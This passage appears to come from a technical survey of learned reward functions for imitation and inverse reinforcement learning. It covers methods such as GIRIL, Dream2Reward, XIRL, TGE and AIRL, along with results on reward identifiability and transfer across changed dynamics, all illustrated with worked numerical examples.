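Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, use data on a diagonal to show this failure in a simple non-linear network, and prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder has it. A linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs any point on the line or plane it has fitted to the data, however far the point is from the data. In their experiments, non-linear autoencoders also reconstructed points well outside the training data and in the gaps between clusters. These failures occurred even with short latent vectors, which are the usual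 way to keep an autoencoder from simply copying its input.

Their subject is anomaly detection, in which engineers use reconstruction error to flag faulty parts or network intrusions. Reinforcement learning is a harder test of the same assumption because a policy searches for states with low error, whereas a fault detector only meets the faults that happen to occur.

AEAIL's training can repair such a gap, but only after the policy reaches it. If the policy speeds up to 100, its state-action pairs enter the training objective, and the next updates raise the error there, though later updates may undo this. If a new policy trains on a frozen copy of the autoencoder, any gaps that policy finds will remain.

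### Rewarding high prediction error

Yu, Lyu and Tsang (2020), in *Intrinsic Reward Driven Imitation Learning via Generative Model*, reward a high error instead. Their method, Generative Intrinsic Reward driven Imitation Learning (GIRIL), trains a variational autoencoder to model the transitions in a demonstration. The encoder receives a state and the next state and infers the action between them. The decoder receives a state and an action and predicts the next state. Yu and colleagues then freeze both networks and train a new policy on the reward

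$$r_t=\lambda\,\|\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\|^2$$

where $\hat s_{t+1}$ is the decoder's prediction and $\lambda$ is a positive scale, set to 1 in the experiments.

Suppose that a single number describes the next state and the decoder predicts 0.2. If the actual number is 0.3, GIRIL's reward is 0.01, and if it is 0.9, the reward is 0.49. AEAIL's formula would instead give the smaller error the higher reward, 0.99 compared with 0.67. GIRIL's reward encourages the agent to go where the demonstrator did not. An agent that copied the demonstration exactly would receive almost no reward, because the decoder has learned to predict those transitions.

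Yet agents trained this way played Atari games very well. Each demonstration ended when the player lost its first life, so it was much shorter than a full game in most cases. These are the average scores:

| Game | Demonstration | Expert, full game | GIRIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 600 | 734 | 993 | 228 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 2,448 | 3,202 | 286 |
| Breakout | 305 | 346 | 427 | 1 |
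| Q*bert | 8,150 | 13,442 | 42,706 | 8,737 |
| Seaquest | 440 | 1,899 | 2,022 | 0 |
| Kung Fu Master | 6,500 | 23,489 | 23,544 | 1,325 |

GIRIL outscored the expert on all six games, though only slightly on Kung Fu Master. It also passed a kind of retraining test, because the policy started from scratch on a frozen reward. The result depends partly on the scale of the reward. Yu and colleagues divided the rewards by a running estimate of their spread in every game except Seaquest, where this would have lowered the score from 2,022 to 732. Without the division, the Space Invaders score fell to 566, below the demonstration's score.

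Yu and colleagues say the reward both captures the player's intentions and encourages exploration. Their results support the second claim more than the first. A baseline adapted from a method for curiosity-driven exploration, which rewards prediction error in a different way, beat the expert on three of the games. More demonstrations also didn't help GIRIL. On Space Invaders, it scored 1,074 with one full game, 978 with five and 910 with ten. If the reward captured the player's intentions, more examples should have made it more accurate.

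A simpler explanation is that surprise and success are correlated in these games, because a player who survives and clears levels keeps seeing new screens. The reward is also never negative, so a longer game earns more of it. That could explain why GIRIL kept a simulated pole balanced for 990 of 1,000 steps, if the run ends when the pole falls. Yu and colleagues did not train the same networks on random play, which would have shown how much the demonstration contributes.

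GIRIL's reward discourages success in tasks where nothing more happens once the agent succeeds. A robot resting on its charging dock sees the same image at every step, which the decoder can predict, so docking earns almost nothing. A flickering lamp in the hall stays unpredictable however long the robot watches it, so the best policy under this reward would be to stay in the hall and watch the lamp.

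### Scoring a movement against a prediction

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also trains a generative model only on successful demonstrations. It scores the robot's actual movement by how well it agrees with the model's prediction of how the scene should change next, rather than using the model's error as the reward.

A frozen encoder turns each camera image into a latent vector. The generative model receives four consecutive images and a written instruction, such as to put the cucumber on the plate, and predicts the latent vector half a second later. Subtracting the current latent vector from the prediction gives the expected change $v$. Subtracting it from the latent vector that the robot actually produces gives the observed change $u$. The reward combines the agreement in direction with the agreement in size:

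$$m=\exp\Big(-\Big|\log\frac{\|v\|}{\|u\|}\Big|\Big),\qquad r=\cos(u,v)\,m-0.3\,(1-m)$$

The result always lies between −1 and 1. The factor $m$ is simply the shorter of the two lengths divided by the longer. If the model expects a change of (2, 0), the formula gives these scores:

| Observed change | What the robot did | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Moved as expected | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Moved half as far | 0.35 |
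| (4, 0) | Moved twice as far | 0.35 |
| (0, 2) | Moved sideways | 0 |
| (0, 0) | Stalled | −0.3 |
| (−2, 0) | Moved backwards | −1 |

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues scored 400 recordings from a real robot, 234 of them successes. They measured how often a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. Dream2Reward reached 0.95, compared with 0.93 for ROBOMETER, a model that estimates how far a task has progressed, and 0.41 for Robo-Dopamine, another progress model. Without the written instruction, Dream2Reward fell to 0.80.

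They then used the same trained model to score each recording by its denoising energy, a measure of how well the generative model fits its input. The result was 0.458, slightly worse than guessing. This is direct evidence against the assumption that a low generative error means success. A generative model may fit a frame badly because the scene is visually complex, or fit a frame well even though the robot has stopped moving.

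The figure of 0.95 may overstate how well the score separates success from failure. Of the 234 successes, 200 were human demonstrations, while every failure came from a trained policy, so a score that only distinguished human movement from the policy's would also do well on this test.

Policies trained on the frozen reward provide stronger evidence. In simulation, new policies trained with Dream2Reward almost always closed a drawer and a microwave, whereas Robo-Dopamine's reward produced no working policy for either task. On four tasks with a real robot, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues labeled recordings with Dream2Reward's reward, trained a value estimate on the labels and used that estimate to guide a cloned policy. The guided policy succeeded in 69 of 200 trials, compared with 34 for the cloned policy alone and 56 with ROBOMETER's reward. The gain over the cloned policy alone is clear, but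 chance could explain the difference from ROBOMETER.

The formula has a weakness once the task is finished. Suppose the corridor robot is on its dock and the model predicts no further change. If the robot stays still, its reward is 0 per step. If it backs out, the sizes of the predicted and actual changes disagree completely and it loses 0.3, but it then gets 1 for docking again exactly as predicted. Going back and forth therefore gives it 0.7 every two steps, more than it gets by staying docked. A designer can prevent this by ending each run at the first success. *Dream2Reward*'s stability proof also excludes such cases, because the direction of a very small predicted change is mostly noise.

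### Distance to the goal

Other methods use only an encoder and reward the agent for getting close to something in the latent space. In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) wanted a reward that would work for an agent whose body differs from the demonstrator's. For example, a human hand can scoop up five pens at once, but a two-fingered gripper has to carry them one by one, so it can't copy the hand's movements. But both pass through similar stages, such as having all the pens in the cup.

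XIRL trains its encoder with temporal cycle-consistency, which finds these shared stages without any labels:

1. Encode every frame of two videos of the same task, and pick frame $t$ from video A.
2. Find its match in video B by averaging B's latent vectors, with a weight of $\exp(-d^2)$ for a frame at distance $d$.
3. Find the match of this average back in video A in the same way, and compute the average frame number $\mu$ at which it arrives.
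4. Adjust the encoder to reduce $(\mu-t)^2$.

If the trip starts at frame 10 and returns to frame 14, the loss is 16. Giving every frame the same latent vector would not eliminate the loss, because the trip would then always return to the middle of the video. The loss is lowest when the encoder places frames from the same stage close together and frames from different stages further apart.

Zakka and colleagues then freeze the encoder $\phi$, average the latent vectors of the last frames of all videos to get a goal embedding $g$, and define

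$$r(s)=-\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\|\phi(s)-g\|^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the average distance between the first frames and the goal. If that distance is 3, a robot at the start earns −9/3 = −3 per step. At a distance of 1 it earns −0.33, and at the goal it earns 0. Unlike Dream2Reward, this reward makes it best to reach the goal quickly and stay there.

The main experiment used a simulated sweeping task, in which an agent pushes three blocks into a marked zone. The agent's body was a short, medium or long stick, or a gripper with two arms. The long stick can sweep up all three blocks at once, while the gripper often has to fetch them one at a time. Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on videos of three bodies, then trained a new policy for the fourth. In all four cases, the policy learned faster with XIRL's reward than with those of other methods, including a classifier that recognises the last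 frame of a video. It also learned at least as fast as with the true reward, which changes only when a block enters or leaves the zone.

XIRL also learned a reward from videos of people pushing an object, and that reward trained a simulated robot arm to do the same. The arm needed less training than with an earlier method that needed people to pair human and robot frames. These are some of the best results for a frozen reward, because each policy was new and had a body the encoder had never seen.

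### Demonstrations that fail

XIRL's videos all ended in success. In *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024) repeated the sweeping experiment with videos in which the agent delivered all, a few or none of the blocks. They trained on 200 videos for each of three bodies and tested on the medium stick.

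XIRL's policy consistently pushed all three blocks into the zone when the encoder was trained on 200 successful videos per body, but failed to get even one block near it when the videos mixed successes and failures. Mattson and colleagues computed the goal embedding from images of real successes in both cases, so the problem was in the encoder, which had learned the wrong stages. Its training matches the end of each video with the end of every other, which puts the last frames of failures close to those of successes. The learned reward still rose sharply on a recording of a failed attempt.

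Mattson and colleagues used the true reward to sort the videos into 18 groups by quality, as a person might by rating each video, and matched frames only within a group. The resulting policy did far better than the one learned from unsorted videos, but not as well as the one learned from successful videos alone. A reward trained on 5,000 comparisons between pairs of videos did slightly better than the reward trained on sorted videos.

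A common check on a learned reward would have missed the collapse. It asks how often the reward ranks two recorded attempts in the right order:

| Reward | Pairs in the right order | Policy trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| XIRL, successful videos | 84% | Best |
| Comparisons between videos | 85% | Good |
| XIRL, sorted videos | 71% | Good |
| XIRL, mixed videos | 75% | Failed |

The reward that failed to train a policy ranked recordings better than one that succeeded. Mattson and colleagues suggest that a reward can agree with the true one almost everywhere and still be wrong in a small but critical set of states. A ranking test over whole recordings can miss such an error, just as a low average error can hide one in Supervised Reward Inference.

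### Distance to the expert's nearest segments

A single goal image is of little use for a task such as running, which has no final state. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (Qu, Li and Zhang, 2026) instead measures the distance to the expert's whole trajectory. The learner gets one expert episode without actions and a large set of recordings without rewards, mostly from worse policies. It can't interact with the environment.

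Trajectory-level Generative Embeddings (TGE) starts by training a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on segments of 32 steps from the worse recordings. Its encoder half then turns each segment into a latent vector, which TGE scales to length 1. The reward for a state depends on the segment that begins there:

$$r(s_t)=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z_E}\log\Big(1+\frac{\|z_t-z_E\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

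The sum runs over the $m$ expert segments closest to $z_t$. Qu and colleagues use $m=10$ and $\sigma=1$. With only two neighbours, at distances of 0.1 and 0.3, the logarithms are 0.095 and 0.262, so the reward is −0.18. An exact match with the expert earns 0. (One equation in the paper's derivation lacks the minus sign and would reward moving away from the expert, but the formula that the algorithm uses has it.)

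The logarithm keeps the reward informative even far from the expert segments. Moving from a distance of 0.2 to 0.1 from an expert segment raises the reward by 0.087, and moving from 1.6 to 1.5 still raises it by 0.039. By contrast, methods that compare how often the expert and the recordings visit each state give nearly zero weight to every state that the expert never visits, so they can't be used to tell which of two bad attempts is better.

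Qu and colleagues labelled the recordings with this reward and trained policies on them using ReBRAC and IQL, two standard algorithms for learning from fixed data. The table shows results on locomotion tasks where 30 unlabelled expert runs were mixed into a million steps by a mediocre policy. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Task | TGE with ReBRAC | TGE with IQL | Best earlier method |
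|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 97 | 62 | 57 |
| HalfCheetah | 92 | 43 | 66 |
| Walker2d | 108 | 77 | 81 |
| Ant | 130 | 96 | 101 |

With ReBRAC, TGE beat every earlier method by a wide margin, but with IQL the same reward beat them only on Hopper. Part of the difference may come from how Qu and colleagues used ReBRAC. It normally penalises the policy for departing from the recorded actions, and they made this penalty stronger where the TGE reward was high. They therefore also used the reward to select which actions to copy, which is less demanding than using it as an objective. Performance dropped sharply when the encoder received single states instead of segments.

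TGE was weaker on some tasks with a simulated hand. When most of the recordings came from a cloned policy, it scored 11 at opening a door, while an earlier method scored 101. Qu and colleagues suggest that cloned data is consistent enough to suit the earlier method. With human recordings, TGE scored 101 on the same task.

The formula itself may also work poorly in tasks with a definite end, because a segment that matches the beginning of the expert's episode earns as much as one that matches the end. If the hand reaches for the handle just as the expert does but then fails to turn it, every segment before the mistake still earns nearly the full reward. This matters less for running, where the task is to repeat the same motion.

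The policy learns from fixed recordings, so these experiments also don't show what would happen if it could search for states that the encoder wrongly represents as similar to the expert's.

### States that only look like the goal

Zakka and colleagues show a recording in which a robot arm should open a drawer but bumps into it instead. The true reward stays at zero throughout, while XIRL's reward rises as the arm approaches. They count this as an advantage, since an arm that learns by trial and error must reach the drawer before it can open it. But an arm that has learned to press against the drawer may gain little by trying anything else. If its distance to the goal has fallen from 3 to 1, its reward has risen from −3 to −0.33, which is eight-ninths of the possible increase.

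In the drawer example, success still gets more reward than failure. The problem is worse when the encoder maps success and failure to the same latent vector. Suppose a mirror hangs in the corridor robot's hall, and the encoder gives the reflection of the dock's light the same latent vector as the dock itself. XIRL's reward for facing the mirror is then 0, the same as for reaching the dock. Because the robot gets lower rewards while driving through the doorway to the dock, the optimal policy is to turn to the mirror and stay there. A better reinforcement learning algorithm would only learn this policy sooner.

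*Dream2Reward* argues that scoring movements can help when two attempts end in states that look equally advanced, although in one of them the robot has pushed the object in the wrong direction. A reward that depends only on apparent progress gives both attempts the same score. A reward that compares the actual change with the expected change can score them differently, as long as the two attempts produce different changes in the latent space.

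The mirror doesn't meet that condition. If the hall, the doorway and the dock have latent values of 3, 1 and 0, the model predicts a change of −2 from the hall, towards the doorway. Turning to the mirror produces a change of −3, which is in the right direction but 50% larger than predicted, and earns 0.57. The formula penalises the size of the jump but still rewards it, because the robot appears to have skipped a stage. TGE's longer segments don't help either once the robot has stopped, because 32 steps in front of the mirror look like 32 steps on the dock.

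All these scores are computed after the encoder has compressed the image, so none of them can restore a difference the encoder has removed. An encoder that discards irrelevant variation, such as the shape of the robot's body, allows transfer between robots with different bodies, but it may also discard the one detail that distinguishes the goal from its mirror image.

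## What demonstrations leave undetermined, and transfer to new dynamics

Even an encoder that keeps every detail of the state can't supply information missing from the demonstrations. An expert's behaviour in one environment always fits many reward functions. Most of them work equally well in that environment, but some fail when the dynamics change.

### Potential shaping

Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the next state to the reward and subtracts the potential of the current state:

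$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The reward here may depend on the next state $s'$ as well as on the state and action. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the shaping terms along a run that visits $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

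Every potential after the starting one appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. The return of every run from $s_0$ therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

In the corridor, suppose the doorway has a potential of 5 and the other positions have 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving from the hall to the doorway now earns 4.5. Moving on to the dock earns 1 − 5 = −4, and going back to the hall earns −5. Going forward twice from the hall returns 4.5 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.9, the same as before. A trip to the doorway and back returns 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth.

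Multiplying the reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal policies unchanged. According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, any other change may make the wrong policies optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Under the maximum causal entropy model, the remaining freedom has a simple form. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on an earlier theorem about it. Take any expert policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward makes $\pi$ optimal and $v$ its value function:

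$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

where $\alpha$ is the temperature. Full knowledge of the policy therefore still leaves one free number for each state. The corridor's reward table has six entries, and three of them remain free. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is just $\alpha\log\pi(a|s)$, which pays an agent for acting as the expert did.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, shows that if the expert follows the maximum causal entropy or Boltzmann model, every reward that fits the expert's policy ranks all policies in the same order in the original environment. If the expert is instead perfectly optimal and sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, the rewards that fit all have the same optimal policies there, but they can rank the other policies differently. So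 with unlimited data and a correct behaviour model, ambiguity in the reward can't explain why a new policy trained in the original environment fails.

### A reward that fails when two buttons swap

Suppose a robot starts in state A, where pressing left leads to B and pressing right leads to C. The run ends after one step in B or C, and there is no discounting. Only C pays 1, so the expert presses right. If A and C have a potential of 1 and B has 0, shaping gives these rewards:

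| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| In A, press left | 0 | −1 |
| In A, press right | 0 | 0 |
| In B | 0 | 0 |
| In C | 1 | 0 |

Pressing right scores 1 more than pressing left in both columns, so both explain the expert equally well. If the buttons swap destinations, the shaped reward still subtracts 1 for pressing left, so a policy trained on it presses right, ends up in B and gets no reward. A policy trained on the true reward presses left and reaches C.

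The learned reward fails under the new dynamics because the learner stored it as a function of the state and action, so it still penalizes pressing left. Applying the shaping formula to the new dynamics would penalize pressing right instead. If the learner had stored a penalty for moving from A to B, the reward would still have worked after the swap. Fu and colleagues make the same point about any shaped reward $r(s,a)$, because computing it requires the next state under the training dynamics. The function $f$ in the basic version of AIRL converges to the expert's advantage, which is a reward of this kind.

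"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) tests whether a learned reward transfers to new dynamics. It uses random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gives a reward. Under new random dynamics, a policy trained on AIRL's state-action reward did only slightly better than random actions, while a policy trained on a reward that depended only on the state was optimal.

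### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues support the state-only version with a theorem. It assumes that:

- The true reward depends only on the current state.
- The learned reward also depends only on the current state.
- In the training environment, the learned reward gives exactly the expert's policy under the maximum causal entropy model.
- The dynamics are decomposable. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of such links must connect all states.

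The learned reward then equals the true reward plus a constant, so it gives the right policy under any dynamics. (The constant does no harm as long as the agent can't end a run early.)

The proof starts from the difference between the two rewards. Because they give the same policy, the difference must have the form

$$r'(s) - r(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')\,|\,s,a] - f(s)$$

for some function $f$ and for every action $a$. The left-hand side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of $f$ at the next state must be the same for all actions. If each action has a certain outcome, all the states that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step have the same $f$. The links carry this equality from state to state until $f$ is constant everywhere, and the difference between the rewards is then constant too. In the example with two buttons, B and C must have the same $f$, which rules out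 shifting the reward from C to the buttons.

The corridor meets the condition on the dynamics because the robot can reach the hall or the doorway from the hall, and the hall or the dock from the doorway. An expert who follows the maximum entropy model therefore reveals the rewards of all three positions up to a constant. The perfectly optimal expert in Ng and Russell's analysis revealed only two inequalities between those rewards. The maximum entropy expert reveals more because it occasionally makes mistakes, and the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse it is than the best action.

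A robot that must move one square along a row or column of a chessboard at every step does not meet the condition, because every move changes the colour of its square, so no square leads to both colours. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and we add 10 to the reward of every black square and subtract 9 from that of every white square. This adds 10 to the discounted total of every run that starts on black and leaves the total unchanged for runs that start on white, so the best moves stay the same. But a later robot that can stand still would stop on a black square and collect the extra 10 at every step.

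The proof also requires deterministic transitions, which the theorem doesn't list as a condition. Suppose every action leads to one of two states with equal probability. The two states are linked, but the expert can't influence which one it reaches, so its behaviour doesn't show which it prefers. Rolland and colleagues give the exact condition for random dynamics. Each action has a matrix of transition probabilities. Subtracting each of the others from the first and stacking the differences must give a matrix of rank $|S|-1$, where $|S|$ is the number of states and the rank is the number of linearly independent rows. This means the actions must differ enough in their effects to determine every function of the state up to a constant.

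AIRL's practical version writes $f$ as a state-only reward plus a shaping term:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Fu and colleagues show that in deterministic environments where the true reward depends only on the state, $g$ at the optimum equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the optimal value function plus a constant. Because $h$ captures the shaping term, a new policy can be trained on $g$ alone.

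The assumption that the true reward depends only on the state is the hardest one to check. Suppose the left button in the earlier example is wearing out, so the expert loses 1 for pressing it and doesn't care about B or C. The expert presses right, as before. A state-only learner concludes that C is better than B by 1. After the swap, it presses left to reach C and loses 1, while a learner with a state-action reward keeps pressing right and avoids the loss. The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so only prior knowledge of the task can settle which kind of reward to learn. Penalties for energy use, wear or sharp turns depend on the action, so they violate the assumption.

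Even without a change in dynamics, AIRL scored lower when Fu and colleagues switched to a state-only reward. Its score fell by about half on Half-Cheetah, to 892, and by 12% on Ant, to 1,089. This may be because the usual rewards for these robots include a penalty for effort, which a function of the state may not be able to express.

Restricting AIRL's reward to depend only on the state helped when the dynamics changed. In a maze whose wall moved after training, only the policy trained on this state-only reward consistently reached the goal. On an Ant with two disabled legs, a policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl forward and scored 130, while GAIL's original policy scored −59. A policy trained on the true reward scored much higher, at 316.

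### No guarantee from a single environment

Without such restrictions, one environment is never enough to guarantee transfer. Skalse and Abate allow the reward to depend on the next state, which adds another ambiguity. If an expert considers only an action's expected reward, moving reward between the action's possible outcomes does not change the expert's behavior as long as the expected reward stays the same.

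Their example is a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work the same way. One reward that fits their description gives 1 for landing in any of the three cells to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left. Under both, the average reward is 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left, and 0 for trying to go up or down, so no demonstration on the slippery grid can distinguish them. On a dry floor, where every move succeeds, the robot would go right under the first reward and left under the second.

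The theorem covers any two sets of dynamics that differ, even slightly, in at least one state. If the training robot slips on only 1% of its moves, a reward of −1 for landing directly to the right and 199 for landing on the diagonals still averages 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 199 = 1. This reward still reverses the robot's preference once the floor is dry.

Changing the discount factor causes similar trouble, even if the dynamics stay the same. Skalse and Abate describe an agent that can go straight to its destination or stop at a place on the way. Shaping can add 90 to the reward for entering the stop and subtract 100 for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour gains 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. With a factor of 0.8, it gains 90 − 80 = 10, so the new agent may take the detour only because its discount factor is lower than the expert's. Rewards that depend on the next state have this problem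 too, although shaping in that form leaves the optimal policy unchanged when only the dynamics change.

Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the class of rewards can remove some counterexamples. For instance, if the reward can't depend on the next state, it can't be redistributed between outcomes. But redistribution combined with shaping can still produce another state-action reward, as the swapped buttons example shows. If only a single transition can carry a reward, shaping can't produce another reward in the class. These restrictions help only if the true reward belongs to the class and the learning algorithm is limited to it.

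### Watching experts in two environments

The other way to reduce the ambiguity is to collect more varied data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives a general framework for explaining why behaviour from several tasks narrows the set of possible rewards. In the swapped-button example, an expert who demonstrates under both wirings presses the right button before the swap and the left button after it. A penalty for pressing left explains the behaviour before the swap but not after it.

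Rolland and colleagues turn this idea into a test. Two experts pursue the same reward under different dynamics, and the learner knows the dynamics and both policies exactly. Each policy leaves one value function free, but both formulas must give the same reward. For every state and action,

$$\alpha\log\pi_1(a|s) + v_1(s) - \gamma_1\mathbb{E}_{1}[v_1(s')] \;=\; \alpha\log\pi_2(a|s) + v_2(s) - \gamma_2\mathbb{E}_{2}[v_2(s')]$$

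where $\mathbb{E}_1$ and $\mathbb{E}_2$ average over the next state in the two environments. These are $|S|\times|A|$ linear equations in $2|S|$ unknowns, the values of $v_1$ and $v_2$. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. The learner can therefore recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the equations' matrix has rank $2|S|-1$.

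A grid of 100 cells with four actions gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. Rolland and colleagues found that the rank test was satisfied when a random move replaced one expert's chosen move 20% of the time and the other's 40% of the time. It was also satisfied when the experts had the same dynamics but different discount factors. In all 100 sets of random dynamics with 18 states and five actions, the rank was the required 35.

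In some environments, demonstrations leave the reward undetermined no matter how many experts the learner watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, whose changes don't depend on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. An expert may like rainy days, but its behaviour never shows this because it can't change the weather.

A learner doesn't always need to know about such preferences, though. Two experts are enough for a new environment if watching a third expert there would not narrow the possible rewards further. Rolland and colleagues give another rank condition that is necessary and sufficient for this. In the example with the swapped buttons, a learner can work out from two wirings how much better C is than B, but not what a step in A is worth, because the robot always leaves A at once. Adding 5 to the reward for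 both buttons in A would change neither expert's behaviour. The changed reward would still work for any wiring that sends the robot straight to B or C. But if one button kept the robot in A, a policy trained on that reward could press it forever and collect 5 at each step.

Their experiments include a grid with wind whose direction is exogenous. Adding experts with different wind patterns stopped narrowing down the reward after the fourth expert. The learned reward still differed from the true one, but it produced an optimal policy under a wind pattern that none of the experts had faced. In a model of a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799, because the shocks to productivity are also exogenous. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of three given features made it possible to recover the weights exactly.

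### Finite data and small changes

The rank test assumes exact policies, which no finite set of demonstrations provides. Relying on the test without them can go badly wrong, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, an agent moves between two states and receives a reward only in state 1. In one training environment, the next state is state 0 with probability 75%, whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a tiny amount $\beta$.

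The two environments pass the rank test for any $\beta$ above zero. But the experts have almost no influence over where they go, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about which state they prefer. The opposite of the true reward explains one expert's behaviour perfectly and the other's with an error that shrinks as $\beta$ does. In a new environment where one action keeps the agent in state 1 and the other takes it out, a policy trained on this opposite reward is more likely to leave.

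For each environment, the reward changes that its expert's behaviour can't reveal form a subspace, a higher-dimensional version of a line or plane through the origin. Two environments pass the rank test if their subspaces share only constant reward changes. They can pass even if the subspaces meet at a very small angle, but then a small error in the data can move the estimated reward a long way along the direction in which the subspaces nearly coincide. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are.

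The relevant measure is the second principal angle, $\theta_2$. (The first is always zero, because both subspaces contain the constants.) Suppose each expert's policy is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward. Then under any dynamics at all, the new policy's loss by the true reward is at most

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are positive constants that depend on the environment, the reward class and the randomness in the experts' policies. Reducing the angle from 90 to 10 degrees makes this bound about 66 times larger. In a grid with wind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour combined one expert facing north wind with another facing east wind. Stronger wind made the angle larger, and the learned reward then transferred better to south wind and to a calm grid with rearranged controls.

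The bound is too loose to certify a real reward. For the usual entropy bonus, it includes a factor equal to the number of actions raised to the power $2+1/(1-\gamma)$. With four actions and a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, that factor alone is about 17 million. The result is more useful for comparing environments than for predicting a loss.

A single expert can still support transfer to slightly different dynamics. If $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two rewards in the class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the loss by

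$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\Big\}$$

With a perfect fit to the expert, the bound goes to zero as the new dynamics approach the old ones.

This result is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the two answer different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether the learned reward is certain to have the right optimal policies, and they put no limit on the size of the rewards. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size and allow a small loss. On the grid where the robot slips 1% of the time, the misleading reward needed values of 199, so limiting rewards to 1 in size rules it out.

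A weak preference can still be misread. Suppose the true reward for landing to the right is only 0.005, with −0.005 on the left. A learned reward of about −0.005 for landing directly to the right and 1 for the diagonals, with the signs reversed on the left, gives the same averages on the slippery grid. On a dry floor it sends the robot the wrong way, so the impossibility theorem still applies, but the mistake costs only 0.01 per step. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's rewards depend only on the state and action, but shaping obeys the same logic, since a small change in the dynamics can do much damage only if the potentials are large.)

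The guarantee for two experts does not conflict with the theorem, which only covers data from one environment. A designer with a single training environment has to know how large the true reward can be and how much the dynamics will change. Otherwise, the designer needs a justified restriction on the reward or demonstrations from another environment.

### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

Demonstrations take time and money, while changing a simulator's friction or moving a few objects in a laboratory can take little of either. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the dynamics. In each round, the learner picks from a fixed list of environments that share one unknown reward, and the expert demonstrates the task in the chosen environment.

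The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and that the learner knows the expert's temperature. For each set of dynamics $P$, it computes a matrix $H_P$, which measures how sharply the optimal value curves as the weights $\theta$ change. If changing the weights in some direction strongly affects the expert's policy, the matrix is large in that direction, and a few demonstrations are enough to estimate that component of the weights. If the change has no effect on the policy, because it amounts to reward shaping or concerns only unreachable states, the matrix is zero in that direction. The remaining directions form the identifiable subspace of $P$.

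The learner proceeds in two phases:

1. Visit every environment in turn until the estimate of $\theta$ is reliable enough to compute the matrices.
2. Add up the matrices of all the environments used so far to get the accumulated information $H$. Request the next demonstration in the environment with the largest gain, re-estimate $\theta$, and repeat.

The gain compares what an environment offers with what the learner already has:

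$$g(P) = \big\|H^{-1/2}\,H_P\,H^{-1/2}\big\|$$

where the norm picks out the largest value in any direction (and the inverse covers only the identifiable directions). Suppose the learner has accumulated 100 units of information about one weight and 2 about another. An environment that offers 10 more units about the well-known weight has a gain of 0.1. One that offers a single unit about the other weight has a gain of 0.5, so the learner chooses it. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues used a related score that combines all directions.

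The environment with the largest gain is also where the current reward is least trustworthy. Once the estimate is reliable, the loss in each environment is at most its gain times a factor that they all share. Requesting demonstrations where the gain is largest therefore reduces the largest loss among the listed environments.

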